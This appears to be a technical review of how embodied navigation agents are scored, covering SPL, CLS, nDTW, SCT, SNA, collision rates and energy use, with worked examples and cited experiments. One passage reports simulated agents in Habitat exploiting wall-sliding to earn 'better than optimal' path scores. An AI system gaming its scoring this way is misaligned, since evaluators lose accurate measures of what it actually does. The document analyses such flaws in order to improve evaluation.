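Suppose a test has five easy episodes and five hard ones. Agent A solves only the easy ones, each with an efficiency of 0.8. Agent B solves all ten, with an efficiency of 0.9 on the easy episodes and 0.5 on the hard ones. Agent B does better on every episode, and SPL correctly ranks it higher, with 0.7 for B and 0.4 for A, because A's failures count against it. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency over successes, which reverses the order, with 0.7 for B and 0.8 for A.

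A strict step limit can have the same effect on a single agent. If an agent solves three episodes with efficiencies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its average efficiency over successes is 0.67. Under a tighter limit, the agent might run out of steps on the long third route and fail that episode, which would raise the average to 0.9 even though the agent has not changed.

The usual remedy is to compare efficiency only on the episodes that all the agents solved. In the example, those are the five easy ones, where B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.8, which is the right order.

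Comparing agents only on the episodes they all solved can leave little to compare, because each added agent can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it. If five agents each solved 60% of the episodes and their successes were independent, all five would have solved only about 8 episodes in 100. In practice the overlap is larger because agents tend to solve the same easy episodes, but then the comparison doesn't measure how they handle the hard ones. A single weak agent can also exclude most of the episodes that the strong agents solved. Comparing agents two at a time reduces these problems, provided that the evaluators report how many episodes both agents in each pair solved.

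Evidence from tool-using language models suggests that leaving out failures inflates the average. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models a set of tools, such as a calculator, a text reader for images and a web search, and asked questions that required several of the tools. Another language model then judged which tool results were necessary for the final answer. Efficiency was the share of results judged necessary, so an agent that made five tool calls and needed four scored 80%.

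The main results include only correct answers. Kim and colleagues recognised that this could introduce survivorship bias and also scored the failures. The following figures are averages over four judge models.

| Agent | Efficiency when correct | Efficiency when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 45.4% |

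Failed attempts were less efficient than successful ones for these four agents and for the four others that solved enough tasks to compare. The results for those others are less certain because two judges have identical scores for all four, which looks like a copying error. The efficiency gap ranges from almost nothing for the larger Llama model to about 11 points for the smaller one.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an agent is less likely to answer correctly the more unnecessary tools it uses. That may be true, since extra results make the model's input longer and more confusing. But hard questions could also cause both the extra tool calls and the wrong answers. The correct and wrong attempts involve different questions, so this comparison has the same selection problem as the one it was meant to check. A better test would be to run each agent many times on the same question and compare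 its correct and wrong attempts.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest a weighted product of accuracy and efficiency. With equal weights, this has the same form as SPL and would again give the same score to a reliable but inefficient agent and an efficient but unreliable one. Scoring the failures separately is more informative, but navigation researchers can't simply do the same with the path ratio. An unnecessary tool call is still unnecessary when the answer is wrong, but a robot that never leaves the start gets an efficiency of 1, because its path is no longer than the shortest one.

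## When the shortest path is not the wanted path

SPL gives its highest score to the shortest path, so it is a good measure only when the user wants the shortest path. The user usually does when the robot only has to reach a goal position in an empty building. The user may want a different path when someone has told the robot which way to go, when the shortest path runs along a wall, or when pedestrians are in the way.

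### Instructions that describe a route

Suppose someone tells a robot to go through the kitchen to the back door, and it takes the hallway because that is shorter. The robot ignored the instruction to go through the kitchen, but its SPL is 1 because it reached the right place by the shortest path. A robot that goes through the kitchen gets a lower score because its path is longer.

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, give an example in which an agent that heads straight for the goal has an SPL of 1.0, while one that stays close to the described route scores 0.17. They trace much of the problem to Room-to-Room, a widely used dataset of written directions through real buildings. Every reference path in the dataset is the shortest path between its two ends, so an agent that heads straight for the goal also appears to follow the directions.

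They therefore built a harder dataset, Room-for-Room, by joining pairs of paths, and their instructions, where one path ends near the start of the other. In the buildings reserved for testing, the reference paths average 20.2 m, but the shortest routes from start to goal average only 10.1 m. A robot that followed the instructions exactly would have an SPL of about 0.5 on a typical path.

Jain and colleagues also proposed a new measure, Coverage weighted by Length Score (CLS). It is the product of two parts:

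CLS = PC × LS.

Path coverage, PC, is the average of exp(−d / d_th) over the points of the reference path, where d is the distance from that point to the nearest point the robot visited and d_th is the success radius, often 3 m. A point that the robot passed through counts as 1, and one that it missed by 3 m counts as 0.37. The length score, LS, checks whether the robot walked a sensible distance for that much coverage. If L_R is the length of the reference path and L_P the length of the robot's path, the expected length is E = PC × L_R, and

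LS = E / (E + |E − L_P|).

A robot that wandered through the whole building would cover every reference point, but its length score would be low.

To test the measure, Jain and colleagues trained two versions of the same agent, one rewarded for reaching the goal and the other for success plus CLS. On Room-for-Room, the goal-rewarded agent had a higher SPL (10.2% against 7.7%) and a slightly higher success rate (28.6% against 26.1%), but a much lower CLS (20.4% against 34.6%).

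The CLS gap is unsurprising, since only one agent trained on CLS. A better test of whether the agents used the instructions was to cut them to their last five tokens (roughly words). The goal-trained agent's CLS stayed at 20.4%, so it had apparently made little use of the rest, while the CLS-trained agent's fell to 25.3%. But the CLS-trained agent still scored 23.0% with no instructions, more than the goal-trained agent did with the full text, so some of its advantage did not come from reading them. The goal-trained agent walked 32.5 m on average, so its low CLS is probably due more to wandering than to taking shortcuts.

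### Visiting the right rooms in the right order

CLS ignores the order in which the robot visits places. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that goes to the bedroom first can't do the job, but it gets the same CLS as one that visits the places in the right order.

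Their alternative uses dynamic time warping (DTW), an older method for comparing two sequences, such as recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds. It pairs the points of the two paths in order, start with start and end with end, and allows one point to pair with several. DTW is the smallest total distance between paired points that any such pairing can achieve. The normalised version is

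nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d_th)),

where |R| is the number of points on the reference path. A perfect match scores 1. SDTW is nDTW multiplied by success, so it is 0 for any failed episode.

Suppose a bedroom, a kitchen, a study and a porch surround a central hall, and any two of them are 4 m apart on foot. The instruction is to go from the bedroom to the kitchen, then the study, then the porch. The success radius is 3 m, and each path has one point per room visited.

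| Route taken | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, kitchen, study, porch (as instructed) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bedroom, porch | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Bedroom, study, kitchen, porch | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Bedroom, kitchen, study (stops early) | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On the direct route, the kitchen and the study are each 4 m from the nearest point the robot visited. Each counts as 0.26, so PC is (1 + 0.26 + 0.26 + 1) / 4 = 0.63. The expected length is 0.63 × 12 = 7.6 m and the robot walked 4 m, which gives an LS of 0.68 and a CLS of 0.43. For nDTW, the two missed rooms add 4 m each, so the score is exp(−8 / 12) = 0.51.

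SPL is highest for the robot that skipped both rooms. CLS gives a full score to the robot that visited them in the wrong order, while nDTW gives it a lower score, equal to that of the robot that skipped them. Whether those two robots should score the same depends on the errand.

nDTW also depends on how often the robot records its position. If the third robot logged two points in each middle room, its total would rise from 8 m to 12 m and its nDTW would fall to 0.37, because the formula divides by the number of reference points but not the number of points on the robot's path. Ilharco and colleagues describe nDTW as insensitive to the density of points, which is true if both paths have the same spacing.

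In a test of the measures against human opinion, nine people saw sets of five random paths, each beside the reference path, and were asked which paths they would prefer from a robot instructed to take the reference path. SDTW agreed with the human ranking better than SPL did in 219 sets and worse in 17. nDTW agreed better than CLS did in 162 sets and worse in 46. Participants were asked to judge the paths as if they wanted the robot to follow the reference path, so the result doesn't show that people always care about the route.

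Ilharco and colleagues also trained an agent with nDTW as part of its reward. On Room-for-Room, this agent had a higher SPL than one trained to reach the goal (21.4% against 15.0%), with almost the same success rate. In the earlier experiment with CLS, the agent trained to follow the route had the lower SPL. SPL is therefore a poor indicator of which of two agents is following directions.

Both DTW measures are now common. Wang and colleagues' survey defines them alongside SPL, and *GROKE* (2026), which tests the quality of written directions, still recommends them because SPL tolerates shortcuts. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports nDTW for GPT-6 Astra on 100 Room-to-Room tasks, each run three times. At its highest reasoning setting, the model had a success rate of 81.3%, an SPL of 71.5% and an nDTW of 74.0%. About 9% of its successes had an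 nDTW below 50%.

One of these shows why a low nDTW can be hard to interpret. The instruction led from a kitchen through a small living area to a bedroom on the left. Astra reached a bedroom, checked its route against the instruction, went back to the kitchen and then found the right bedroom. It stopped 0.7 m from the goal, with an nDTW of 27.5% and an SPL of 41.2%. nDTW measures only agreement with the reference path, so the detour lowered the score even though Astra corrected its mistake.

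That path is also one of many that would satisfy "go through the kitchen". If the user doesn't care about the exact route, evaluators can check whether the robot entered the kitchen, then compare the distance it travelled with the shortest path that goes through the kitchen.

### Sliding along walls

SPL also has no term for contact with obstacles, and in at least one simulator, contact gave agents an advantage. Kadian, Truong and colleagues reported this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), after testing whether results in Habitat, the simulator used for the yearly contests, would hold on a physical robot.

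When a simulated robot in Habitat drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smooth for human players. Trained agents learned to exploit this by pressing against obstacles and sliding around corners, and some of their paths were "better than optimal", meaning shorter than the shortest walkable path.

This was possible because Habitat measured the path as straight lines between the robot's positions before and after each action. If a robot slid around a corner in one step, the straight line went through the wall, and SPL used the length of that line. The formula capped an episode's efficiency at 1, but the saved distance could still offset mistakes elsewhere. With a shortest path of 10 m, a robot that wasted 1 m looking into a doorway and saved 1 m at corners would get a perfect score.

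A real robot with a bump sensor stops when it touches a wall. To measure the difference, Kadian and colleagues set up a 6.5 m by 10 m lab with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, and scanned each one to make a matching simulation. They tested nine navigation models, which differed in their cameras and training conditions. Each model made five trips per arrangement, repeated three times, in simulation and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. That came to 810 runs, and the physical half took about 40 hours.

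With the settings of the 2019 Habitat contest, the correlation between the nine models' scores in simulation and in the lab was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. When the models were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and the lab. The correlation for success rate was very low partly because nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, which left little variation in those scores. On the robot, the models' success rates differed widely.

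Kadian and colleagues next searched for simulator settings that would better predict the lab results. They tried sliding on and off, with eleven levels of motor noise. The best combination was no sliding and no noise, which raised the correlation to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and cut the reversals from 9 to 5. The contest settings also had no motor noise, so the only change was disabling sliding.

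These correlations are probably a little optimistic, because the search used the same nine models and the same room as the final result. But other evidence also points to sliding. In a separate set of simulated homes and offices, all nine models had a lower SPL once they could no longer slide. The three that had trained with sliding lost 0.27 on average, and the six that had trained without it lost 0.17. (The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so sliding may not explain the whole gap.)

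Disabling sliding removes the reward for contact, but contact then lowers SPL only if it forces the robot to take a longer route. A forward step blocked by a wall adds nothing to the path length, so a robot could bump into the same wall ten times, turn away and still have a perfect SPL.

### City streets that keep moving

Moving obstacles make this worse, because people can walk into a robot that is standing still. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models as delivery robots on 36 routes through simulated cities. The models received camera images and the position of the next point on the route, and chose to move, turn or wait. Pedestrians and vehicles kept moving while a model decided.

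Xu and colleagues define the *safe success rate* as the share of episodes in which the robot arrives without any collision, traffic violation or contact with a hazard such as an oil patch. In the hardest condition, which had the most pedestrians and obstacles, the ordinary success rate was 94.1% and the safe success rate was 0.7%, or 2 of 288 episodes. When the simulator paused the world during each decision, the rates were 91.3% and 19.8%. The robot averaged 40.7 collisions per episode in real time and 3.3 with pauses.

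SPL gave no warning of this. The next table sets it beside the collisions per episode for each model in the hardest condition.

| Model | SPL, paused | Collisions, paused | SPL, real time | Collisions, real time | Safe success, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.926 | 2.5 | 0.984 | 29.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.926 | 5.4 | 0.959 | 36.8 | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.956 | 2.8 | 0.959 | 33.0 | 0% |
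| Grok 4.6 | 0.928 | 2.7 | 0.959 | 78.4 | 0% |
| Inkling | 0.888 | 1.2 | 0.943 | 36.6 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.866 | 3.3 | 0.899 | 18.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.773 | 4.0 | 0.861 | 71.0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 4.5 | 0.851 | 20.9 | 2.8% |

Average SPL rose from 0.90 in the paused tests to 0.93 in the real-time tests, while collisions increased twelvefold. Astra had the best real-time SPL but no safe episodes. Grok tied for second on SPL despite 78 collisions per episode, while the two models with the fewest collisions were both in the bottom three on SPL.

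SPL measured very little here beyond success. The models had a series of nearby points to follow, so all stayed close to the reference route, and their mean efficiency on successful episodes was at least 0.97. About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while a model was deciding what to do, when the robot typically covers no distance.

The simulator can count one long contact as many collisions, so a count of 40.7 does not mean 40.7 separate accidents. The real-time prompt advised the models to prefer safer actions in busy scenes, so the two conditions differed in more than timing. Safe success is a strict measure, because touching a patch of water disqualifies an episode even though the water had no effect on the robot's movement.

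A second experiment kept the prompt the same and changed only how much the models reasoned before acting. Raising the reasoning setting from the default to the highest increased the success rate slightly, from 94.1% to 94.8%, but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. Collisions during movement fell a little, from 6.4 to 5.9. The increase came from people bumping into the robot while the model was reasoning.

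Xu and colleagues also used the simulator for training. They started with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and recorded runs by a planning program that had access to the true positions and speeds of pedestrians. They trained one version of the model to imitate the program and two others with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded episodes and their rewards. The rewards included a penalty for every collision. They tested the models on 16 routes on new maps, running each route twice in the easiest condition, with a fixed delay of 3 seconds per decision.

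| Method | Success rate | SPL | Collisions per episode | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 25.0% | 0.249 | 9.16 | 17.8 |
| Imitation | 87.5% | 0.865 | 5.28 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, program's runs | 78.1% | 0.775 | 2.81 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, program's and own runs | 87.5% | 0.870 | 1.59 | 2.0 |

The last version and the imitator had the same success rate and almost the same SPL, but the imitator had 3.4 times as many collisions per 100 m. An evaluator who saw only success rate and SPL would have called them equal. The comparison somewhat favors the last version, because it learned from 120 additional episodes. The version that used only the program's runs also had fewer collisions than the imitator, but it succeeded less often. None of them was safe, since even the best averaged more than one collision per trip.

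### What each safety measure hides

The simplest remedy is to report a collision rate beside SPL, but studies define that rate differently. *TANGO* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot, measures the share of episodes with at least one collision. *VLNVerse* (2025) measures collisions per navigation step. Suppose that over ten episodes, one robot collides 40 times in a single episode and never in the others, while another collides once in every episode. By *TANGO*'s definition, the first has a collision rate of 10% and the second has 100%, although the first had four times as many collisions. A robot can lower its rate per step by taking more steps, even if it collides just as many times.

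A plain count of collisions also treats them all alike, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out. In RT-SAFE, the worst kind can even lower the count, because being hit by a vehicle ends the episode and leaves no time for further contacts with pedestrians. Fable and Sonnet had the fewest collisions in the real-time test, but they also accounted for 8 of the 17 episodes that ended this way, so their low counts may partly reflect shorter trips.

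Requiring a clean run for success avoids this, since a robot can't improve its score by crashing early. But one light touch then counts as much as 78 collisions. Six of the eight models had a safe success rate of 0% in the hardest real-time condition, so the measure could not distinguish Fable from Grok. It becomes more useful once most runs are clean.

A low rate of clean successes can also mean that the robot rarely arrives or that it hits things on the way. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides this rate by the ordinary success rate, which gives the share of successes that were clean. In RT-SAFE's hardest condition, that share is about 22% with pauses and less than 1% in real time, so nearly all of the shortfall came from safety events on trips where the robot arrived. Like SPL divided by success rate,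 this ratio leaves out failures, so an agent that completes only the easy routes can look safer than it is.

A robot can avoid every collision and still be dangerous, for example by speeding past a baby with a few centimetres to spare. Bae and colleagues built 625 simulated kitchen scenarios in which a robot passes one of 18 obstacles, keeping the position and route fixed while changing the obstacle. They measured whether robots were most cautious near living things, less cautious near fragile objects and least cautious near sturdy ones, judging caution by distance, speed and smoothness. The models they tested did not follow this order consistently, even with explicit safety instructions. Their index measures only the order, though, so a robot that was reckless around everything could get a perfect score by being slightly less reckless around babies.

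The last option is to include a penalty in the score. In one analysis, Xu and colleagues calculate the penalty by adding collisions, hazard contacts and ten times the number of traffic violations. They acknowledge that the factor of ten is a choice, not an estimate of harm, and they don't test other values. In the hardest real-time condition, the averages per episode were 40.7 collisions, 1.8 hazard contacts and 0.18 violations, so collisions made up about 92% of the total penalty despite the extra weight on violations.

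A penalty inside SPL would similarly have to convert collisions into distance. If each collision counted as 5 m of extra walking, a robot that hit two people on a direct 10 m route would score 0.5, the same as one that walked 20 m and hit nobody. On a direct 100 m route, the same two collisions would lower the score only to 0.91.

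## Time, number of actions and energy

A robot that spins on the spot for half a minute doesn't lengthen its path, so its SPL doesn't change, even though the spin takes time, actions and battery power. Evaluators can measure all three directly, but each measure leaves something out, and two of them can rank the same pair of robots in opposite orders.

### Episode length

The simplest measure is the number of steps in an episode, where a step is one action by the agent. Counting steps requires no map or reference path. The average is easy to misread, though, because it depends heavily on how failed episodes end.

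Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five episodes, taking 50 steps each time. If it wanders in the other two until it reaches a limit of 500 steps, it averages 230 steps per episode. If it gives up after 5 steps instead, it averages 32, although its successful runs are identical. A timeout also records only the limit, not the number of steps the agent would have needed, so a limit of 1,000 could raise the first average to as much as 430.

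In *ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), simulated factory robots have to find the source of a sound in the dark. Some of the systems that failed have short trajectories only because they made little progress.

Averaging over successes alone removes this problem but brings back the selection effect that distorts efficiency scores. In *Energy-Aware Open-Vocabulary Detection Scheduling for Low-Power Robotic Autonomy* (Basit and Shafique, 2026), a small wheeled robot searched for a bottle or a cup. In successful missions, it first detected the object after 25.9 s on average when its detector ran up to eight times a second, and after 0.9 s when the detector ran up to twice a second. But when failures were included, missions lasted longer at the lower detection rate (140 s against 93 s). Basit and Shafique attribute the 0.9 s to easy cases among the successes, not to faster searching.

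Some studies turn the step count into a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the step limit. In *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to collect paper balls scattered through several rooms. Its efficiency on a successful episode is

(T_max − S) / T_max,

where S is the number of steps it took and T_max is the limit. A run of 50 steps scores 0.5 under a limit of 100 and 0.9 under a limit of 500, although the agent did exactly the same thing. A generous limit therefore makes every agent look efficient, and scores from tests with different limits aren't comparable. It is also hard to tell how much room for improvement is left, since a score of 1 would require finishing in no steps at all.

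Sun and colleagues report an average score of 0.54 for people and 0.34 for a trained agent, which means that people used 46% of the allowed steps and the agent used 66%. People completed every episode, while the agent completed 60%. If the episodes the agent completed were mostly the easier ones, the real gap is larger.

The score is more meaningful when the limit varies with the episode. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a test of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, limits each episode to three times its reference length. If the limit were three times the fewest possible steps, a perfect run would always score 2/3 and a run twice as long 1/3. But evaluators who know the fewest possible steps don't need the limit in the formula. *RoboTron-Nav* (2025) reports "episode-length weighted success", which has the same form as SPL but compares the episode's length with the shortest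 possible episode length.

### Success weighted by number of actions

Batra and colleagues point out that SPL doesn't penalize turns, so an agent could turn in a full circle to get a panoramic view before moving. They also see an advantage in leaving turns out, because path length doesn't depend on how designers divide movement into actions, so evaluators can use it to compare different robots.

Chen, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation*, count the turns with a measure called success weighted by number of actions (SNA). For one episode,

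SNAᵢ = Sᵢ × aᵢ* / max(aᵢ, aᵢ*),

where aᵢ is the number of actions the agent took and aᵢ* is the number needed to follow the shortest path. The final score is the average over all episodes, as with SPL.

Chen and colleagues tested agents that search a building for a sound, such as a ringing phone. Their own agent picks a point a short distance away and leaves a planning program to drive there. An earlier agent chooses every step and turn itself. In one set of buildings, with sounds that were new to both, the two agents had the same SPL (34.7%) and similar success rates (52.8% for the new agent and 50.9% for the earlier one). Their SNA scores were 27.1% and 16.7%. (The paper's text describes the new agent's SPL as slightly lower, which contradicts its own table.)

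The difference seems to come from how the agents choose actions. When Chen and colleagues removed the intermediate points and the planner from their agent, its SPL on a familiar sound fell from 86.6% to 79.8%, but its SNA fell much more, from 70.7% to 48.4%. An agent that decides again at every step can turn left, turn back and turn left again, which adds actions but no distance.

SPL and SNA can also rank systems differently. Huang and colleagues compared two older systems in factories that neither had trained in, with simulated echoes.

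| System | Success rate | SPL | SNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGNet | 40.7% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| SoundSpaces | 34.4% | 27.2% | 16.2% |

MAGNet succeeded more often and had the higher SPL, but its SNA was lower because it took so many actions. Dividing its SPL and SNA by its success rate gives a mean efficiency of 0.74 for distance and 0.31 for actions, so many of its actions were probably turns on the spot or pushes against obstacles. Even in the easiest sound condition, Huang and colleagues' system was less efficient in actions (0.73) than in distance (0.95).

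The trouble with counting actions is that designers decide what one action is. A robot that spins once to look around and then drives 10 m down a straight corridor in steps of 0.25 m needs 40 forward steps plus the actions for the spin.

| Turn per action | Actions for the spin | Total actions | SNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 36 | 76 | 0.53 |
| 30° | 12 | 52 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 4 | 44 | 0.91 |

The robot makes the same movement in all three cases. Some action sets also contain steps of several sizes. In *Answering Without Arriving*, the robot can move 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m at a time, so 10 m takes 10 to 40 actions. An agent can therefore lower its action count by choosing larger steps, without moving any faster.

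Evaluators also have to decide which actions to count. *Omnidirectional Information Gathering for Knowledge Transfer-based Audio-Visual Navigation* (2023) reports SNA without counting the actions its agent uses to collect information, on the grounds that they are irrelevant to decision-making. A physical robot that had to turn to collect the same information would still spend time turning. SNA compares agents fairly only if they have the same action set and their actions are counted by the same rules.

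### Success weighted by completion time

Measuring time in seconds avoids the choice of units, because a turn costs however long it takes. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, considered reporting the average time of successful episodes. They decided against it because the number doesn't show how fast the robot could have been, and because it would be longer in any dataset with larger buildings. Their measure, SCT, has the form of SPL again:

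SCTᵢ = Sᵢ × Tᵢ / max(Cᵢ, Tᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the time the robot took and Tᵢ is the shortest time in which it could have reached the goal, given its top speed and the way it steers.

How a robot steers matters because the fastest route is not always the shortest. A *point-turn* robot can only drive straight or turn on the spot, so it has to stop at every corner. A *unicycle* robot can also drive and turn at the same time, as many small wheeled robots do, so it can take a corner in a smooth curve.

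In Yokoyama and colleagues' simulations, both kinds of robot have a top speed of 0.25 m/s and can turn at 10° per second. Suppose the shortest route to a goal is 10 m long and has corners that add up to 360° of turning. A robot that turns on the spot at each corner drives for 40 s and turns for 36 s, so it takes 76 s. A robot that follows a curved route of 10.5 m at full speed takes 42 s. (If the curve also adds up to 360°, the robot turns at about 8.6° per second on average, which is within its limit.)

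The first robot scores higher on SPL, with 1.00 against 0.95. If 42 s is the fastest possible time, the second scores higher on SCT, with 1.00 against 0.55. With one action per second, the robots take 76 and 42 actions, but both get a full score on SNA because the reference is the 76 actions along the shortest path. Yokoyama and colleagues criticise SNA for this choice of reference.

The size of the gap depends on how fast the robot turns. At 30° per second, the corners take only 12 s, and the first robot's SCT rises from 0.55 to 0.81.

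Working out the fastest time is harder than finding the shortest path, because it depends on which way the robot is facing as well as where it is. Yokoyama and colleagues adapted RRT*, a standard planning method that grows a tree of possible routes outwards from the start. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random point on the open floor, often near the best route found so far.
2. Work out the fastest way to get there from each nearby point already in the tree. This is an arc at full speed, with a turn on the spot beforehand if that saves time.
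3. Discard any arc that would hit an obstacle. Attach the new point by whichever remaining arc gives the earliest arrival from the start, and record the direction the robot faces when it arrives.
4. Check whether any neighbouring points can now be reached sooner through the new one, and reroute them if so.

After many repetitions, the program takes the time of the quickest branch that reaches the goal as its estimate of T. Many short arcs can approximate a more complicated curve. Because the program only finds routes that the robot could drive, its estimate is more likely to be too long than too short, which tends to make SCT slightly too high. If the true minimum is 40 s and the program finds 42 s, a 50 s run scores 0.84 when it should score 0.80.

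Yokoyama and colleagues trained one point-turn agent and two unicycle agents with the standard reward for this task and tested them on 497 episodes in new buildings. The SPL and SCT figures below cover only the 87% of episodes that all the agents in the study solved.

| Agent | Success rate (all episodes) | SPL | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-turn | 94.2% | 95.1 | 71.3 |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | 93.2% | 90.7 | 90.4 |
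| Unicycle, 15 actions | 94.4% | 89.7 | 88.4 |

The point-turn agent ranks first of the three on SPL but last by a wide margin on SCT. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most about 2 points either way, so noise does not explain either gap.

Yokoyama and colleagues used the fastest unicycle time as the reference for all three agents, so a point-turn robot would often fall short of a full score even if it drove perfectly. The point-turn agent's low SCT of 71.3 therefore doesn't mean that it learned badly. A shared reference is right for choosing between two robots. Measuring how well each agent learned to use its own body would require a separate reference for each type of robot, but then a slow robot and a fast one could both get full scores.

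The result also held on a physical robot in an apartment. Yokoyama and colleagues raised the turning speed to 30° per second because slower commands often produced little or no movement. They also used agents trained with a modified reward. Each of the two agents made three runs on each of two routes, for 12 runs in total.

| Agent | Average time | Average distance | SPL | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
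| Point-turn | 73.5 s | 6.81 m | 91 | 37 |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | 47.8 s | 6.95 m | 89 | 57 |

The unicycle robot drove 14 cm farther and arrived about 26 s sooner. The two-point difference in SPL is smaller than the variation between runs, so SPL alone gives no good reason to prefer either robot. An SCT of 57 means that the faster robot still took nearly twice as long as necessary. Two routes in one apartment are too few to say how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

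SCT can miss the time an agent spends thinking. If a simulator stops the clock during each decision, as in the paused tests of delivery robots by Xu and colleagues, a slow model gets the same score as a fast one. If the clock kept running and the robot stood still for 3 seconds before each one-second action, the 42 s route would take 168 s.

### Cost of transport

Engineers who build walking robots often report the *cost of transport*, which *X2-N* (2026), a paper about a humanoid robot that can switch between feet and wheels, defines as

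CoT = E / (m g d).

E is the energy used, m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²) and d is the distance travelled. The units cancel, so engineers can compare robots of different weights. The term sometimes has a looser meaning. *ECO* (2026), also about humanoid walking, describes it as energy per unit distance, without dividing by the weight.

Cost of transport measures how much energy a robot uses relative to its weight and the distance it travels. A 20 kg robot that uses 400 J to walk 10 m has a cost of transport of 400 / (20 × 9.8 × 10) = 0.20. If it takes a 20 m route to the same place and uses 800 J, the result is still 0.20 because energy and distance both double, whereas SPL would be lower for the longer route. Turning on the spot raises cost of transport because it uses energy without adding distance, but it doesn't affect SPL.

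Many studies measure energy use when the robot has no route to choose. *Design of Q8bot* (2025) uses the motor current of a miniature four-legged robot trotting in a straight line. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) combines 38 stretches of walking by a Unitree G1 humanoid, 258 m in all, and discards the beginning and end of each so that only steady walking counts. Both methods are reasonable for comparing gaits, but a robot crossing a cluttered house spends much of its time starting, stopping and turning.

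Studies also differ in what they count as energy. The Q8bot figure covers only the motors. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) separates the total into electronics, motor drives and locomotion. The researchers measured the robots' power use at rest by running down fully charged batteries, once with the robot hanging from a crane with its drives on, and once on the ground with its drives off. For the same walk, a total that includes the electronics will be higher than one that covers only the motors.

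### Energy per completed task

A simple change makes the cost of transport sensitive to detours. If ℓ is the shortest distance to the goal and p is the distance the robot travelled, dividing by ℓ instead of p gives

E / (m g ℓ) = CoT × p / ℓ.

The 20 kg robot now scores 0.20 for the direct route and 0.41 for the detour. *MRS-CWC* (2025), which describes a group of linked robots crossing rough ground, similarly divides the energy the group uses by its progress towards the target, measured at the closest point it reached. This gives failed trips a score too, but a group that nearly arrives and then moves away is still scored on its closest approach.

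Evaluators could also apply the form of SPL to energy, multiplying success by E* / max(E, E*), where E is the energy the robot used and E* is the least energy that could complete the task. The next table gives this score for the two robots from the timing example and a third that drives a 21 m detour at full speed. Each robot weighs 20 kg and has electronics that draw 10 W. Driving uses a further 30 J per metre, and turning on the spot uses no extra energy. The curved route is the reference for both time and energy.

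| Route | Time | Energy | SPL | SCT | CoT | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, turning on the spot | 76 s | 1,060 J | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 10.5 m, curved | 42 s | 735 J | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 21 m, curved detour | 84 s | 1,470 J | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The shortest route uses 44% more energy than the curved one because the electronics keep running while the robot turns. With these figures for driving energy, the curved route uses less energy in total whenever the electronics draw more than about 0.44 W. The computer on Basit and Shafique's robot drew at least 8 W on average, so for a slow robot like this one, time predicts energy use better than distance does. If a robot's motors use much more power at high speed, its fastest trip might not use the least energy.

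The minimum energy is much harder to calculate than the shortest path. *Energy-Efficient Path Planning with Multi-Location Object Pickup for Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that on uneven ground the shortest route does not necessarily use the least energy. It also criticises earlier planners for assuming a constant load, when a robot gets heavier as it collects objects. The minimum then also depends on the order in which the robot picks them up.

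Some evaluators calculate a minimum for just one part of the energy. *Bench-NPIN* (2025) tests robots that must push objects out of their way. It estimates the minimum work needed to overcome friction and compares this with the work the robot actually did on the objects. *Bench-Push* (2025), a similar test, also reports this effort separately from the path-length score, so that heavy pushing is visible even when the route is short.

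Most recent studies that measure energy over a whole task report the total without a minimum to compare it with. The totals still show that a robot that draws less power can use more energy. Basit and Shafique compared three fixed limits on how often their robot's object detector could run, and a fourth method that adjusted the rate during the search. They ran each method on ten missions of up to 180 s. The last column below is the total energy of all ten missions divided by the number completed.

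| Detector rate | Average power | Average duration | Average energy | Missions completed | Energy per completed mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 per second | 9.35 W | 93 s | 867 J | 7 of 10 | 1,238 J |
| Up to 5 per second | 8.92 W | 114 s | 1,020 J | 7 of 10 | 1,457 J |
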